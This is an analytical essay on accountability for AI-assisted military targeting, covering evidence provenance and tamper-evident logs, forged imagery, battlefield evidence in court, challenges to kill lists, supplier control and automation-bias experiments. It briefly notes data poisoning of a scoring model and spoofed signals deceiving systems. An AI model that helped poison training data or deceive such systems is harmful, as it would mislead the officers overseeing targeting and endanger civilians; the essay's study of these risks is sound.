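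Logan asks which of these an AI output is, and suggests fixing a "point zero" after which an inquiry would treat data as altered. Most AI outputs are forensic, because the software has analysed something, but the log of an output is a document. In Airwars's fictional strike, a log could prove that the system gave Christo seven out of ten at a particular minute, but even a perfect log would not support the forensic claim that he was probably a fighter. An armed force that blurred this difference could present a genuine printout from its own system as proof that the system's assessment was correct.

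It's also hard to say which version of an image counts as the original. Digital cameras adjust colours and compress files, and satellite companies correct their pictures for terrain and viewing angle before customers see them. These changes are widely accepted, but a generative model that sharpens a blurred frame may add details the camera never captured, such as the barrel of a rifle. A workable rule would be to keep the earliest existing version, record every later change, and require a justification for any change that could have affected the conclusion drawn from the image.

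Chris Jenks and Eric Talbot Jensen, whom Wells quotes, imagine an AI system that uses other sensors on the battlefield to decide where a drone flies and when it records. The same system then sharpens the video and applies facial recognition. No person watched the scene or chose the footage, so no eyewitness can vouch for it. Makayla Beitler and Jensen suggest calling a separate expert to testify about each part of the process. Wells finds this persuasive but notes that it is untested.

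Layers of software can fail in combination even when every expert can truthfully testify that their own layer worked. For instance, a sharpening program might work well for human viewers but introduce patterns that confuse the face-recognition program. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) accepts that users need to understand how the layers work together as well as separately, and calls this "highly challenging". Its authors work for the defence supplier Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, so they have practical reasons to know.

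### From the sensor to the officer

Engineers have two standard tools for protecting digital records, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different string, so anyone who has kept the original string can detect the change. To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to sign the hash, and other people can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are true.

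These tools could protect much of the evidence in Christo's case. The drone's camera, for example, could sign every frame together with the time and its position. But if an enemy broadcast false GPS signals, the drone would misjudge its position and sign the wrong coordinates. A reviewer could still prove which camera had taken the picture, and might discover the wrong position by comparing the full frame with known landmarks. That comparison would not be possible if headquarters had kept only a close-up of four men and a truck, with the landmarks cropped out.

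Signatures and encryption also make it harder to alter data on its way to headquarters without being noticed. But an attacker can record a genuine message and send it again the next day, and its signature will still be valid. Receiving systems guard against this with time stamps and sequence numbers, which also reveal missing messages. Mislabelled data can cause as much trouble as an attacker. In 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's screens and caused an alarm. A signed "exercise" label might have prevented it if the live display had automatically blocked any data with that label. The message log would let a reviewer establish what reached headquarters and when.

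The database stores Christo's text message with his call records, his phone registration and a machine translation. Software can hash each entry and log every change, which makes secret tampering harder. Authorised changes may be the bigger danger. For example, a clerk might merge the files of two men with the same name. The reviewer needs to see the database as it stood when the analyst used it, because if someone overwrites the entry with a correction after the strike, the evidence of the mistake is lost.

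The scoring model's training data is further removed from the strike but could matter just as much. Developers can hash every example so that nobody can swap one later without detection. Hashing doesn't help if the data was already wrong, whether because an attacker "poisoned" it with false examples or because a careless worker labelled every man with a shovel as armed. If a reviewer later suspected that the model confused shovels with rifles, good records would still let them find the shovels in the training data and see who had labelled them.

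Military engineers constantly update their models, as Klonowska has pointed out, so a reviewer also needs to know which version scored Christo. A hash can identify the model file and its settings, including the threshold of seven out of ten. If the force has kept that version and the original inputs, the reviewer can run the case again. Some models generate their outputs partly at random, so the score may vary, but a hundred repetitions would show whether seven was typical. The reviewer can do none of this if the model ran on a supplier's computers and the supplier has deleted it or claims it as a trade secret.

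The log of the output should include what the user saw as well as what the system calculated. In a scenario from Anneken and colleagues, a submarine's software cannot determine whether a vessel is military or civilian. A heat map on the screen shows that the software is giving weight to a harpoon, which has wrongly raised its confidence that the vessel, a fishing boat, is military. An officer who saw the heat map could correct the error. If the log kept only the label "military", a reviewer couldn't tell whether the officer had ignored a clear warning or never received one.

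Finally, the system can log whose account approved the strike, which items that person opened and for how long. The log can mislead, because several people may share an account and a page may stay open for ten minutes without anyone reading it. But if the log showed that nobody had opened the original of the "launching soon" message, the analyst could hardly claim to have weighed it. The record will include the officer's reasons only if the officer wrote them down or said them on a recorded line.

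The people who keep these logs may also have reasons to change them. One safeguard is to calculate each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash together:

hash of entry 100 = H(entry 100, hash of entry 99)

Here H is the hash function. Anyone who deletes or rewrites entry 40 changes every later hash. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the force would also have to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone outside the chain of command, such as a parliamentary inspector. The inspector would not have to see any secrets, because nobody can read the log from its hash. A government in the position of the United States in Tolimir's trial could use the same method to prove that it hadn't altered a photograph since 1995, without explaining how it took it.

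Even with such safeguards, records get lost. If each of the seven links in this chain had an independent 95 per cent chance of surviving intact, all seven would survive in only about 70 per cent of cases (0.95⁷). A force that stored data only about its strikes would also have no record of the people whom the system flagged and officers cleared. A reviewer needs data on both groups to estimate how often the system is wrong.

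Official principles already call for much of this. In 2020 the US Defense Department made "traceable" one of its five principles for AI, which includes auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warned in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that such principles can be difficult to turn into concrete actions. Their work came out of a national commission on AI and security, and they had been asked to help close this gap between principles and practice.

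### Forged pictures and staged scenes

Armed forces control the keys in their own cameras, but their software also takes in commercial satellite images and social media posts. Wells warns that faked or manipulated material from these sources could lead to faulty military analysis.

The best-known public standard for tracing pictures comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed history of how the file was made and edited. This helps people prove that their pictures are genuine. But the history can get lost when someone uploads the picture to a website or takes a screenshot of it, and a forger can leave it out, so its absence proves very little. In a war, many pictures from residents will have no such history, and an army that ignored them all could miss a photograph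 showing that a supposed barracks is now a school.

Satellite pictures are tempting to forge because most people have no way of checking them on the ground. A forger can generate a whole scene, or take a real picture and add aircraft to a runway or remove a playground. Analysts can look for shadows that fall in the wrong direction, but better image generators will make fewer such mistakes. It is safer to get the original file from the satellite company, or to compare the picture with one that another company took on the same day. *Satellite Imagery as Evidence for International Crimes* (International Justice Monitor, 2015) listed the lack of accepted forensic standards among the main obstacles to using such images at the International Criminal Court. Without agreed methods, judges may struggle to decide between an expert who calls a picture genuine and one who calls it fake.

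False signals can deceive a system even when no image is involved. Merchant ships and airliners broadcast their identity and position in messages that normally carry no digital signature, so someone with a suitable transmitter can fake the presence of a ship or give one ship another's name. A navy can check the claimed position against radar, but radar may show only that something is there, without identifying it.

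An unaltered picture can also show a staged scene. After France withdrew from Mali in 2022, fighters from the Russian Wagner Group reburied about a dozen dead Malians outside a base that the French had recently left, and social media accounts blamed France for a massacre. Photographs of that grave could have passed every check of origin, integrity and currency, because they could have been both recent and unaltered. The deception failed because a French military drone had filmed the men burying the bodies. France was not a neutral source, but the footage showed how the bodies got there, which photographs of the finished grave could not show.

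A government could fake an attack as a pretext for war. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American and British officials published secret intelligence to discredit a pretext that they believed Russia was preparing. If a warning system automatically collected videos of a fake attack, it could treat hundreds of unedited recordings as strong evidence that the attack was real. Checking the files for signs of editing would not expose the fraud, so analysts would have to ask who was at the scene before the first recording began and whether anyone without a stake in the story had seen the attack.

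### Battlefield evidence in court

Wells uses the term "battlefield evidence" for material that armed forces obtain during operations and prosecutors later use. It includes captured documents, phones, fingerprints, intercepted calls and drone footage. In 2017 the United Nations Security Council urged states to share information from conflict zones to help prosecute foreign terrorist fighters. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, surveyed 27 national authorities in 2020 and concluded that national law does not generally exclude battlefield evidence.

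No single set of rules governs authentication, and courts differ on when a party has to prove it. In the International Criminal Court's Katanga case, the judges held that they could not admit an item unless the party offering it could show it was authentic. In the same court's Lubanga case, a different panel was more willing to wait and assess reliability at the end of the trial. According to the Leiden Guidelines, poor authentication of aerial and satellite images usually affects how much weight judges give them rather than whether judges admit them.

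Soldiers find it hard to meet police standards for collecting evidence. They may have only five or ten minutes at a site, possibly under fire, and their first concern is to finish the mission and leave. They may not photograph where each item lay or note who picked it up, which leaves gaps in the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held the item.

Such evidence can still be convincing if it contains details that investigators can check. In 2007 a British man, Anis Sardar, left fingerprints on the sticky tape of bombs planted near Baghdad. Nearly a decade later, forensic scientists matched the prints, which linked him to the bombs in a way that an ordinary photograph of them could not, and a British jury convicted him of murder.

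Drone footage usually needs more supporting evidence. In June 2022 a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone filmed Russian soldiers attacking a civilian couple's car near Izium and then throwing the wounded husband into a ditch. When Ukraine recaptured the area, police collected shell casings and interviewed the victims. They also found intercepted calls in which a Russian soldier described the same events to his wife and a friend. A prisoner of war helped to identify the speaker as Klim Kerzhaev, a company commander. A Ukrainian court sentenced Kerzhaev to 15 years in prison in his absence, so he did not dispute the evidence in court. The footage established what had happened, but investigators needed the calls and the prisoner's help to identify who was responsible.

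Secrecy is often a greater obstacle than damaged or missing material. Armed forces classify almost everything they collect, and a state normally needs an ally's permission to pass on intelligence the ally provided. Wells expects AI to make officials more cautious about releasing material, because they cannot be confident that releasing an item would be harmless if nobody can tell how much it influenced a model's conclusion.

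An inquiry into a government's own use of force would be even harder. An army has some interest in helping to convict enemy soldiers, but little in releasing a file that shows its own officers relied on an outdated map. If the army had deposited a hash of the file with an inspector before the strike, the inquiry could check whether the file it eventually received was the one the officers had used, but the hash wouldn't force the army to hand the file over.

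## Contestability: who can challenge a target or a threat assessment

Lawyers at the Yugoslavia tribunal also had to dispute evidence based on records that someone else held. Prosecutors tried Vujadin Popović and six other Bosnian Serb officers over the Srebrenica massacre, and relied partly on DNA to identify the dead. The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) had compared DNA from bones in the mass graves with blood from relatives of the missing. Defence experts attacked its methods and its scientists' credentials, but the judges wrote that the defence testimony "serves only to strengthen the conclusion" that the DNA analysis was reliable. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Popović et al* dates the judgment to June 2010.

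Whether that was fair depends on how good a chance the defence had of finding a mistake.

### What the defence could examine

The defence's DNA expert, Dr Stojković, wanted to see the electropherograms, the graphs whose peaks correspond to the numbers in a person's DNA profile. Without them, another scientist can't check that the laboratory read the numbers correctly. According to the ICTY transcript of 30 June 2008, Stojković criticised one ICMP report for giving a statistical result without the profiles behind it, and another for giving the profiles without the statistics. The ICMP had also carried out at least 4,415 analyses before its laboratory was accredited, though Stojković accepted that this didn't make them wrong.

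Defence lawyers asked for the identification records in January 2008. Prosecutors passed on what they had, such as death certificates and exhumation reports. One prosecutor admitted that he hadn't known what an electropherogram was until he read a report in May. The presiding judge saw no fault in this, since Stojković hadn't asked the defence for the electropherograms either, but the judge did explain how to get them.

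The defence had asked for raw data on every Srebrenica victim. By the following April, it had the data on 30 of the 39 victims from a site called Bišina, according to an ICTY (2009) transcript. The ICMP had promised relatives that it would use their blood only to identify the missing, so it asked for their consent before giving any data to a criminal court, and some families refused.

Thomas Parsons, the ICMP's director of forensic sciences, told the court that 30 cases could show that the laboratory's general standard was high, but not that it had never made a mistake. If 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no errors only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). If 3 per cent were wrong, that would happen about 40 per cent of the time. An error-free sample would therefore have been good evidence against a 10 per cent error rate, but not against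 a 3 per cent one. The sample also wasn't random, because it depended on which families agreed.

Parsons also discussed inconsistencies in the ICMP's list, which numbered about eight among some 10,000 entries. One involved identical twins, whose DNA was the same. Others might have come from labelling errors, in which case the DNA matched the right family but the paperwork linked it to the wrong remains. According to the ICTY, another expert had made a similar point in November 2008, calling DNA analysis the crown of an identification but saying that errors can enter when people extract, store or interpret the material.

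### When surviving a challenge counts as evidence

Suppose an analysis has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and a critic would find such a flaw 80 per cent of the time. If the critic finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5 per cent. If the critic would find the flaw only 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 18 per cent. In general, if q is the initial chance of a flaw and d is the chance that the critic would find it, the chance of a flaw after the critic finds nothing is q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

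A critic needs access to the methods and data, enough competence to understand them, and enough time. The chances of meeting these requirements multiply, so a critic with a 90 per cent chance of seeing the relevant data, a 90 per cent chance of recognising the flaw, and a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time will find the flaw about 8 per cent of the time. There must also be a judge who can reject the evidence, or finding the flaw makes no difference.

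The *Popović* defence did fairly well by these standards. It had qualified experts, judges who didn't work for the laboratory, and more than two years between its first request for the records and the judgment. Its main weakness was access, but time was also limited. In another ICTY transcript, defence counsel asks a different expert, Dušan Dunjić, about his written complaint that he hadn't had enough hours to complete his analysis. The judges had good reason to trust the DNA evidence more after the challenge, but they would have had better reason if the defence had chosen which cases to examine.

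### Critics inside the chain of command

American targeting doctrine requires staff to "vet" a target before a strike by checking the intelligence behind it, and to "validate" it by checking that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. Staff can see secret material that outsiders cannot. But if they vet a target by consulting the database that produced it, they can confirm only what the database contains.

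Military lawyers also have access to commanders, whom they advise during operations. They review new weapons and help to run the system for reporting violations. Horvitz and colleagues quote a 2019 document from a Pentagon advisory board, which counted more than 10,000 military and civilian lawyers in the department. A lawyer can say whether an 80 per cent chance that someone is a fighter leaves too much doubt, but may be unable to tell whether a score of 80 per cent from the software corresponds to an 80 per cent chance.

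Military lawyers also have little time to challenge a target. If ten lawyers were reviewing targets at all times while a force struck 1,000 targets in 24 hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of one lawyer's attention. The lawyers only advise the commander, who makes the decision. Lawyers may also worry about their careers, particularly since Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of three services.

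Analysts who disagree with an assessment can be better informed than anyone assigned to criticise it, but their objections may change nothing. On the eve of Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council in February 2003, the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball emailed a CIA colleague to question Curveball's reliability. The colleague replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say", according to the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report. A written objection may also never reach the person deciding, as reportedly happened with an analyst's note about the site in Minab, but it can still prove to a later inquiry that somebody raised the doubt in time.

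Some organisations appoint a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan or conclusion, rather than wait for dissent. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, a red team reviewed the evidence that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Its members reportedly put the chance at between 40 and 60 per cent, while the CIA's most confident analysts put it above 90 per cent. President Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid anyway. That was a reasonable response to the criticism, so red teams shouldn't be judged only by how often they reverse decisions.

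After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence service created a unit to argue against prevailing assessments. In the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, the unit's head reportedly questioned the view that Hamas was deterred, but the view didn't change.

Experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001 may help explain why. Groups came up with more and better ideas when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. People can discount an assigned critic as someone doing a job. This suggests choosing critics who already have doubts, though laboratory discussions are very different from a headquarters at war. None of these cases shows how often assigned critics stop a mistaken strike. An armed force could find out more by recording every objection and what happened to the target. If its red team reviewed 5,000 targets and never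 stopped one, either very few of the targets were mistaken or the team missed nearly all the mistakes.

### A second model on the other side

A language model can argue against a target or threat assessment within seconds, which makes it attractive when people have no time to argue. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this approach in 2024. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a story the judge couldn't read, and software marked which quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

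In Airwars's fictional strike, the analyst had three minutes to review the evidence against Christo. In that time, a second model could have flagged that nobody had checked the translation of "launching soon", or that three trips near a military base mean little if the main road passes it. A second model would have been less useful if the file itself was wrong. The story in Khan's experiment contained the answer, but a targeting file may omit the crucial fact, and two models given the same outdated record will both base their output on it.

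A model instructed to object will do so every time, so the mere existence of an objection gives the commander no information. Busy officers will soon learn to skip the text. It might help more to ask the model for a specific check that could prove the assessment wrong, such as having a speaker of the dialect read the original message. The officer would then have to do the check or record why there was no time for it.

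### Two journalists and the kill list

A person whom an army has wrongly identified often knows things that no internal critic does, such as why they were on a certain road. In March 2017, two journalists, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, tried to use that knowledge before another strike could kill them. They sued the American government because they believed they were on its "kill list". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains that this is an unofficial name for the people the government had approved for killing or capture under the law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

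Zaidan, a Syrian and Pakistani citizen, had worked for Al Jazeera for more than 20 years and had interviewed bin Laden. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he claimed that an American intelligence document called SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist from metadata on his patterns of communication and travel. A reporter who regularly meets militants may have much the same metadata as a courier who works for them.

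Kareem, an American who reported on rebels in Syria, said that five strikes had narrowly missed him between June and August 2016. Two hit his news organisation's office in Idlib. Another hit the spot where he had been setting up an interview, while he was on a nearby hill. A drone missile destroyed one of his team's vehicles and overturned the one he was sitting in, and in August a blast went off yards from his car.

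The two journalists said that the government had given them no notice and no chance to refute the evidence. Courthouse News reported their complaint that there was no administrative procedure for challenging a listing. Reprieve's *Stop Unlawful Drone Strikes Update* reports that, at a hearing in May 2018, the government argued that people on the list had no right even to offer information to the agencies that compiled it. Reprieve campaigned on the journalists' side, so its account is partisan.

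In June 2018, Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims because he lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which depends on showing an injury that a court could remedy. He had a document that he said named him, but he hadn't shown that it had put him on the kill list. Collyer let Kareem pursue his constitutional claims, including that the government had denied him due process. She dismissed three other claims, including that his listing was arbitrary, as political questions outside the courts' authority.

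Even this partial victory was unusual. Lawfare's *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF* noted that courts had previously refused to allow such cases. Collyer had dismissed a suit over the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American member of al-Qaeda. At the hearing, she distinguished the two cases because al-Aulaqi had claimed to be a terrorist, whereas Kareem said he was "just a journalist doing his job", as ZNetwork's *How Do You Get Off the US Kill List* quotes her.

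Kareem then asked the government whether it had targeted him and on what basis, what process it had used, and whether it had carried out the five strikes. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold information from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. Two senior officials filed public statements, and Collyer read secret ones that Kareem's lawyers couldn't see. She dismissed the case in September 2019. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), she began by acknowledging that there may be no right more essential than due process before the government takes a life. But she concluded that disclosure could hinder operations in Syria, expose intelligence methods and help people escape.

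On appeal, FindLaw reports, Judge Patricia Millett called it an "extraordinary" proposition that the executive could decide alone to kill American citizens. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that proposition. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), it set aside Collyer's decision and ordered her to dismiss the case for lack of standing instead. Syrian, Russian and other forces were also fighting in Syria that summer, and Idlib and Aleppo were major battlefields, so the court found it possible, but not plausible, that the United States had fired all or any of the missiles at Kareem in particular.

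The Supreme Court refused to hear the case and, according to Reprieve, gave no reason. The case had spent nearly four years in the lower courts without any judge publicly determining whether Kareem was ever on a list.

The appeal judges' caution about the strikes was reasonable, since a reporter who works near the front line may well have several narrow escapes. But Kareem lost because he couldn't show who had fired the missiles, which was one of the things he had asked the government to disclose. Although the privilege ruling no longer stood, he still had no way to get that information. In the 2021 *Brief of Amicus Curiae Bilal Abdul Kareem in Support of the Respondents*, filed in another secrecy case, he argued that the privilege had ruled out any relief for him. He had competent lawyers, plenty of time and at least one judge willing to hear him, but he could not mount a real challenge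 without the evidence.

### Claims after a strike

Survivors of an attack don't have to prove that one might happen. They may also have evidence that no drone could collect, such as who lived in a house and why visitors came. American courts have still been reluctant to hear their claims. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the D.C. Circuit refused to consider a claim by relatives of two Yemenis who died in a 2012 drone strike, because that would have meant second-guessing a military decision. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately that oversight outside the courts was failing.

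By contrast, a Dutch court ruled in November 2022 that Dutch forces had acted unlawfully when they bombed a walled compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in June 2007, because the government hadn't adequately explained what information had made the compound a military target. The claimants didn't have to reconstruct the military's reasoning, because the court expected the state to provide it. If more courts took this approach, armies would have a strong incentive to keep the records they need to explain their targeting decisions, though in this case the ruling came 15 years after the bombing.

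### Challenging a case for war

A threat assessment is even harder to challenge afterwards. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) compare AI with cryptography. When a code fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it, so the failure may become obvious. But if a government launches a pre-emptive strike because an AI system interpreted troop movements as preparations for an attack, it's nearly impossible to prove the interpretation wrong. When no attack comes, the government can say that its strike prevented one.

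Critics therefore need to be heard before the decision to use force. In February 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency received documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. On 7 March its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents weren't authentic. He was a competent outsider with access to the evidence, and he succeeded in discrediting it. But the governments that invaded Iraq less than two weeks later had already decided to fight, and he had no power to stop them.

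A parliament can have the power to challenge a threat assessment. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a British government motion on military action in Syria. Most members had seen only a short public summary of the intelligence, so they could reject the government's case but could hardly test it. Before a parliament approved a war based on an AI forecast, at least a small group of members would need access to the forecast, its record and the analysts who disagreed with it.

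### What suppliers control

In *Popović*, lawyers on both sides depended on the ICMP for the laboratory's raw data. The ICMP released only part of it, and did not always tell the prosecution when it updated its procedures. A military that buys AI may depend on its supplier in a similar way. The supplier has the training data and knows how the model has changed, while the military knows which targets it gave the model and what happened next. A critic would need both kinds of information, but the supplier could withhold its part as a trade secret and the military could withhold its part as a military secret. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* calls the combination of an opaque model and a secretive military a double black box, and suggests that the relationship with the developer may add a third layer of opacity.

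Müller and colleagues highlight the "integrators" who work between a system's developers and its users. They fit the system into an existing organisation and make sure users can interpret and question its output. Integrators include project managers, interface specialists and lawyers, and they may be the only people who know both what a score means in the software and how officers read it.

Müller and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without integrators with the case of American officials who discussed an attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal in 2025. An official accidentally added a journalist to the chat because his phone had saved the wrong number after an automatic suggestion. The encryption worked, so an inspector who examined only the encryption would have found nothing wrong. Inspecting an AI model without the databases, settings and screens around it could miss problems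 in the same way. Integrators know about those parts, but they usually depend on the supplier or the military for their jobs, so a force that wants their criticism has to protect them when they give it.

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may restrict how the military uses a model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and when the two couldn't agree, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

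Officials had a serious argument that a private company shouldn't decide what an elected government may lawfully do with its armed forces. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which a developer is well placed to judge. But a general restriction on use doesn't let anyone challenge a particular target, and a supplier may not be able to see how a military uses its model on secret networks. Unrestricted government use wouldn't let outsiders examine the model either. To allow that, a contract would have to give independent testers access to the version in use and let them run it on real cases.

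### Speed, secrecy and warning the enemy

Armed forces have good reasons to resist letting more people challenge targeting decisions. If a government told people they were on a target list, civilians could object, but fighters would hide. In the district described earlier, where a classifier flagged 19 fighters and 49 civilians, notifying everyone flagged would warn all 19 fighters. Even telling only the people who weren't on the list would be risky, because anyone who asked and got no answer could guess why. An enemy could also use a complaints procedure to learn what triggers the software, or flood the procedure with false claims.

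Some of these objections apply only to telling people their status. A government could accept information without confirming anything. A journalist could submit phone numbers, employers' letters and travel plans, and an official outside the targeting unit could compare them with the secret file. The official would have to treat this material with suspicion, since a terrorist could send forged letters, but some claims would be easy to check.

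The American no-fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft, is a limited precedent. A federal court ruled in 2014 that it gave people no meaningful way to challenge their listing, and the government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents whether they were on it. A mistake on a target list can kill someone rather than just keep them off a flight. However, the police can usually reach a listed traveller, while they may be unable to reach someone on a target list.

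Secret evidence can still be challenged. In some British security cases, a "special advocate" with clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns. The advocate normally can't discuss it with that person afterwards, and so may never learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, had to know enough of the case against them to give their advocates effective instructions. A government would be much less willing to disclose that much to someone it was planning to kill, but it could still appoint an advocate to examine the file.

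There may be no time for a hearing when a rocket crew is about to fire, but there is time when a name stays on a list for months. By Kareem's account, about two months passed between the June strikes and the August strike, long enough for an advocate to review the evidence.

A challenge can also fail because nobody has arranged for it to reach the people who need it. Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the hospital was on their no-strike list. In October 2015 an American gunship took off without that list and attacked the hospital by mistake, killing 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and the charity reached an American officer by phone at 2:20. Commanders didn't realise what was happening until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing.

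## What human review can and cannot add

People chose the target in Kunduz and fired on it from a gunship, so a government that promises to keep a human involved in AI-assisted strikes is promising a safeguard that was already present there. The promise is much more useful if that person can find a mistake and stop the attack.

The usual terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop", describe only a person's place in the process. People in the loop must authorise each use of force, while people on the loop supervise a system that attacks unless they veto it in time. Bode warns that putting someone at the end of the process may give only the appearance of control.

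*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from Peter Asaro's earlier requirement that whoever verifies a target must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. To add anything, a reviewer needs independent information, time and competence, as any critic does. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, whereas a critic in court can leave that decision to the judge.

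In Airwars's fictional strike, a reviewer with independent information would have had the untranslated "launching soon" message, since the translation came from the system under review. A competent reviewer would have been able to read the dialect, or at least known what a score of seven out of ten meant. Authority to refuse means that a refusal stops the strike and doesn't end the reviewer's career. It also depends on what happens if the reviewer hasn't answered when time runs out, because if the attack then goes ahead, hesitating has the same effect as approving it.

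Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are mistakes. Three kinds of reviewer would change the result like this:

| Reviewer | Mistaken targets refused | Correct targets refused | Strikes approved | Share of strikes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves almost everything | 1 | 9 | 990 | 10% |
| Refuses a fifth of targets, without better information | 20 | 180 | 800 | 10% |
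| Checks an independent source | 70 | 45 | 885 | 3.4% |

The second reviewer refuses the most targets and would look the strictest in an annual report, but prevents mistakes only by preventing strikes in general. An army could find out which kind of reviewer it had by mixing in targets it knew to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers caught. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons. The software would have to remove the false targets before anyone could strike them.

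### Time for a thousand targets

Twenty reviewers working for 24 hours without a break could give each of 1,000 proposed targets about 29 minutes of one person's attention. A single reviewer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve all 1,000 in about five and a half hours. In both cases, the army could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

A competent reviewer with 29 minutes can open the original images, find a recent satellite picture and perhaps get a linguist on the phone, while one with 20 seconds has time only to read the label and the score. Allowing 29 minutes per target requires 20 people at their desks around the clock, which takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Targets also don't arrive evenly. If half of them arrived within six hours, the time for each of those would fall to about 14 minutes.

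Reviewers could spend less time on straightforward targets, such as tanks in open country. If they gave ten minutes each to 800 of these, they would have about 104 minutes for each of the other 200. The risk is that they would sort some targets wrongly. If they used the software's own confidence score, a school with an outdated military label could easily get only ten minutes of review.

Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon before a House committee, said that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Iran war from weeks to hours, and described its tools as amplifying human judgement. The increase in speed alone doesn't show whether that description is accurate. It could be if staff used the time they saved to check targets more carefully, but if they used it to process more targets, each one may have received less attention than before.

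Some decisions will never leave time for human review. Devitt suggests that people deliberate beforehand, much as patients write directives telling doctors how to treat them if they lose the ability to decide. Commanders would work through a fast system's decisions in slowed-down simulations and then set out what it may do. This is a plausible way to govern defences against incoming missiles, where the same kind of threat recurs. It's less help with a list of target buildings, because commanders can't learn from a simulation that one of them became a school last year.

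### Machine advice in the laboratory

Even a reviewer with enough time may simply agree with the machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures of places in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot give a randomly chosen opinion, then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

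In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, they changed it in 67 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. They changed their decision about whether to kill about as often as their identification. Giving the robot a human shape made little difference.

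The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they never learned whether its answers were right. People in the second experiment still rated it as clearly better at the task than themselves. They had no evidence of the greater ability that would make deferring to it sensible. They could check its answers only against a fading memory, which put them in much the same position as a reviewer who can see only the system's output. More encouragingly, participants were less willing to abandon an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies.

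*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a larger sample and a less dramatic task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an algorithm or a human analyst. They changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with Holbrook's, because it includes cases where the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer.

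People with a moderate background in AI relied on the algorithm most. Those who knew very little or a lot relied on it less. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers more likely to trust AI too much, if it teaches them what AI can do before how it fails.

### Cadets, radiologists and tired operators

Both of those experiments used civilians. In May 2025 researchers gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier trials, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent.

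These percentages seem to cover every easier trial with AI advice, including those where the algorithm merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. The cadets did five easier trials each and received AI advice on about 44 per cent of them, which makes roughly 520 trials, close to the paper's count of 516. If the percentages do include those confirmations, the 44 per cent refusal rate greatly overstates how often cadets refused good advice, and the 3.9 per cent figure understates how often bad advice misled them. A separate analysis of trials with wrong advice put the chance of following it at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

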